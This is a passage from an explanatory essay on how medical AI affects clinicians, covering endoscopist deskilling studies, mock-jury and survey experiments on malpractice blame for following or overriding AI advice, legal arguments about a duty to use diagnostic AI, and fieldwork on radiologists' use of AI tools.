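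Both studies' findings could be correct, because they tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once clinicians stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI while they had it. If they were largely ignoring it, they would not have come to rely on it much.

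A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team discusses, found that unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use. The title of an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is stronger than the study's design supports, because skills can change over three years for many reasons. Randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI or not for a year, then comparing how both groups perform without it, would give a firmer answer.

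The unaided detection rate affects patients only when endoscopists work without AI. If the Polish decline is real and AI adds eight percentage points to the original 28.4%, patients as a group would be worse off only if endoscopists worked without AI in more than 57% of colonoscopies. But if the rate with AI is 25.3%, as it was in those Polish centres, endoscopists would find adenomas in fewer patients than before even if they used AI every time.

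## Mock juries, surveys and fieldwork: the pressure to agree with the machine

Trials and patient records show what clinicians did with a machine's answer, but rarely what they feared would happen if they rejected it. Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed on a brain scan, and the radiologist looks closely and decides that the bright spot is a harmless calcium deposit. If she is wrong, the patient's lawyer can tell a jury that the machine found the bleed and she dismissed it. *Radiologist burnout*, a paper on the causes of stress in the profession, reports that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so the evidence may still exist years later.

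She could protect herself by reporting a possible bleed and asking for another scan, even though she doesn't believe there is a bleed. That would be deliberate deference. It differs from strong automation bias, in which she would trust the machine more than her own eyes, and from compliance, in which a rule would oblige her to agree with it. Teaching her to spot the machine's errors would not help, because she has already spotted this one.

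The radiologist's fear is reasonable, partly because a jury hears only about her failures. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 10 show a bleed. She confirms nine of the bleeds and correctly dismisses all 90 false alarms. She is right about 99 of the 100 scans, but the case most likely to reach a court is the one bleed that the AI flagged and she dismissed.

### A missed brain bleed

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In it, 282 mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice claim against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it before seeing the AI's result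 and again afterwards. If half of the jurors judged each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 11 to 33 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The extra reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed either way. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look to jurors like passive deference to the machine. That explanation doesn't fit this case, because the radiologist had contradicted the machine. Jurors may have thought that reading the scan only once was careless.

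AuntMinnie also reports that the researchers think reading twice takes longer but should, in theory, reduce automation bias and make diagnoses more accurate. The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence about jurors, because grading first barely protected the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment. Double reading may therefore be more effective at protecting radiologists from lawsuits than at preventing diagnostic errors.

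According to AJMC (2026), the news site of a managed-care journal, the experiment cannot predict real outcomes, and nobody knows whether reading twice would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. The experiment also cannot show how much extra blame comes from contradicting a machine, since the AI flagged the bleed in both versions. *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (2025), by the same group, had made that comparison. Jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong, so a radiologist's lawyer may help her by telling the jury about the 90 false alarms.

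### Blame for accepting and for rejecting advice

A doctor who agrees with an AI can also harm a patient and face a lawsuit. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) compared the blame doctors receive for accepting and rejecting an AI's advice. In March 2020 they asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

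Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals. In Germany a judge decides malpractice claims and usually relies on a court-appointed medical expert, so physicians' opinions carry more weight there than the public's. ETH Zurich funded both studies.

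The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose that the patient received:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

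(Tacconelli and colleagues print one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

In 2020, US adults rated either dose 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with it, and rated the standard dose 0.68 points higher than the other dose whether or not the AI agreed. Agreement with the AI therefore did more to make a doctor look reasonable than following ordinary practice did.

Tacconelli and colleagues say that their American results replicate the earlier ones, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But in 2023 the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the change may come from differences in the sample and question wording.

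When the AI recommended an unusual dose, US adults in 2023 rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally, so jurors like these would put little pressure on a doctor to follow unusual advice. The pressure is strongest when the AI recommends standard care. All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice. A doctor who departs from an official reference is in much the same position, because the reference is usually both standard care and the machine's answer.

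These participants judged a dose rather than a diagnosis. They knew the patient had come to harm, and they heard no expert witnesses. The German physicians also judged someone else's decision and did not say what they would have done themselves.

#### When self-protection harms the patient

A doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit depends on how likely each choice is to harm the patient, as well as on how jurors would judge her afterwards. Suppose every harmed patient sues, and jurors find against the doctor in 50% of cases if she followed the machine and 75% if she overrode it. She thinks that her own choice has a 5% risk of harm, which gives her a 3.75% chance of losing a lawsuit. (All these figures are invented.)

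| Risk of harm from the machine's choice | Her chance of losing a lawsuit if she follows it | Safer choice for her | Safer choice for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Override | Override |
| 7% | 3.5% | Follow | Override |

In the second row, she protects herself by choosing the treatment she thinks is more dangerous. With these figures, that happens only when the machine's choice is less than one and a half times as risky as her own. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore distort close decisions, but a doctor who saw a serious danger would still have a selfish reason to override the machine.

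### The argument that courts will require the machine

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), two law professors and a computer scientist, argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that American malpractice law will eventually force doctors to use diagnostic AI. For a long time, a doctor could defend herself by showing that she had done what other doctors in her area did. Courts increasingly compare her with specialists across the country, and many states ask what a reasonable doctor would do, so even a common practice can be negligent. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held that an ophthalmologist should have tested a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young, because the test was cheap and the disease was damaging.

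Courts can also be quick to expect doctors to use new technology. They soon expected X-rays for suspected fractures, and automated defibrillators became the standard for emergency crews about ten years after the first clinical reports. AI could spread even faster, because a clinic can send its images to a remote computer without buying much equipment. Froomkin and colleagues conclude that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, a doctor who doesn't use it will be negligent if something goes wrong, and one who uses it but overrides it will be taking a "terrible malpractice risk".

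They expect human checking to decline after that. Hospitals will need and train fewer diagnosticians, and developers will build later machines using databases filled with the machine's own diagnoses. If the machine always misdiagnoses a certain set of symptoms, the databases will hold no evidence for a better diagnosis, and few experts will be left to suspect the error. Froomkin and colleagues would therefore change the law so that good care requires a doctor to take a meaningful part in diagnosis, though they admit this would be expensive.

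Their proposal would keep a doctor involved, but she would still be afraid to disagree. They recognise this and call for further rules to balance the value of human judgement against each patient's interest in the best outcome. The two are hard to balance if the doctor's involvement makes diagnosis worse, as Emanuel and his co-authors fear. In EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replies that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs judgement and intuition. This is a reason to keep doctors, but it doesn't settle whether they should be able to overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

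Froomkin and colleagues also give an example of the law favouring a machine that turned out not to be better. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths in labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that hope, but the malpractice verdicts continued, and doctors still monitor most American births this way. An official reference could become entrenched the same way, particularly if a medical body chose it because it was cheap and uniform.

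### Official endorsement as a source of legal duty

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law accuracy alone creates no duty to follow a machine. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the doctor's actions and that opinion has a logical basis. A machine that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than a particular doctor treating a particular patient.

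Berz argues that a doctor may have a duty to follow an AI only if regulators have approved it, an official body such as NICE has endorsed it for that use, and the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it gave its answer. Even then, she may depart from that answer if she can give a reason based on evidence rather than a vague unease, for example that her patient is unlike those in the AI's training data.

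This answers Froomkin's argument about accuracy, but it makes official endorsement matter more. If courts applied the same reasoning to eGFR, a family doctor who rejected a result would have a good defence if she had recorded that her patient was a bodybuilder, but a weak one if she merely felt that the result was wrong.

Berz's condition about understanding the answer would exclude many accurate neural networks. Mishra argues in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine* that doctors can provide an acceptable standard of care without an explanation of the machine's answer. If courts accepted that view and kept Berz's other conditions, a doctor might have to justify rejecting a machine's answer that nobody could explain to her.

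#### Records that protect the doctor

Berz also shows how recording a disagreement with the machine can help the doctor. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. English courts have sometimes drawn conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it should have kept. A radiologist who writes down why she dismissed a flag gives a court something to assess besides the bad outcome. Berz thinks that a doctor who agrees with the machine may also be negligent if she blindly follows an output that contradicts clinical signs.

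The essay *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes doctors as facing liability both for relying on a wrong AI and for failing to use an accurate one. Aiersilan proposes that hospitals formally protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. But clinicians don't know for certain that a recommendation is flawed when they override it, so to remove their fear of liability, hospitals would also have to protect careful overrides that turn out to be mistakes.

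No court appears to have ruled on whether a doctor is negligent for rejecting a more accurate AI's diagnosis. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Berz relies on English rulings about ordinary clinical guidance. In those cases, judges treated following the guidance as strong evidence of reasonable practice and expected doctors to explain departing from it.

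### Radiologists and managers at work

Researchers have to watch doctors at work to find out whether such pressures change what they do. Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf did this at a major American hospital. Their *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021) follows managers there as they evaluate five AI tools, all of which had scored well on standard accuracy measures. None met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them out.

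The managers then looked into the ground truth, which was a set of labels from qualified experts. They realised that the experts' answers were uncertain, as with PathAI's liver biopsies. In ordinary work, experts deal with that uncertainty through practical know-how that labels don't capture, for example by comparing a scan with an older one or asking a colleague. The managers could investigate this because they were still evaluating the tools, but a radiologist who gets a doubtful result during a shift has no time to find out how the developers chose the labels.

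*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz et al., 2022) describes radiologists in three departments who used AI to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. The AI's answers often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI's answers in their final decisions, and they worked out how each answer related to what they already knew. Those in the other two did not do this, and left the AI's answers out of their decisions.

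These radiologists also worked under American malpractice law, so the fear of contradicting a machine evidently does not always stop doctors from doing it. But this was one hospital, and the tools were older than those now in use. The departments that ignored the AI may have discarded good advice along with bad. Fieldwork is better at revealing disagreement than self-protective agreement. An observer can see a radiologist set the AI's answer aside, but can't tell whether a radiologist who agrees with it was convinced or was protecting herself, unless she is willing to say.
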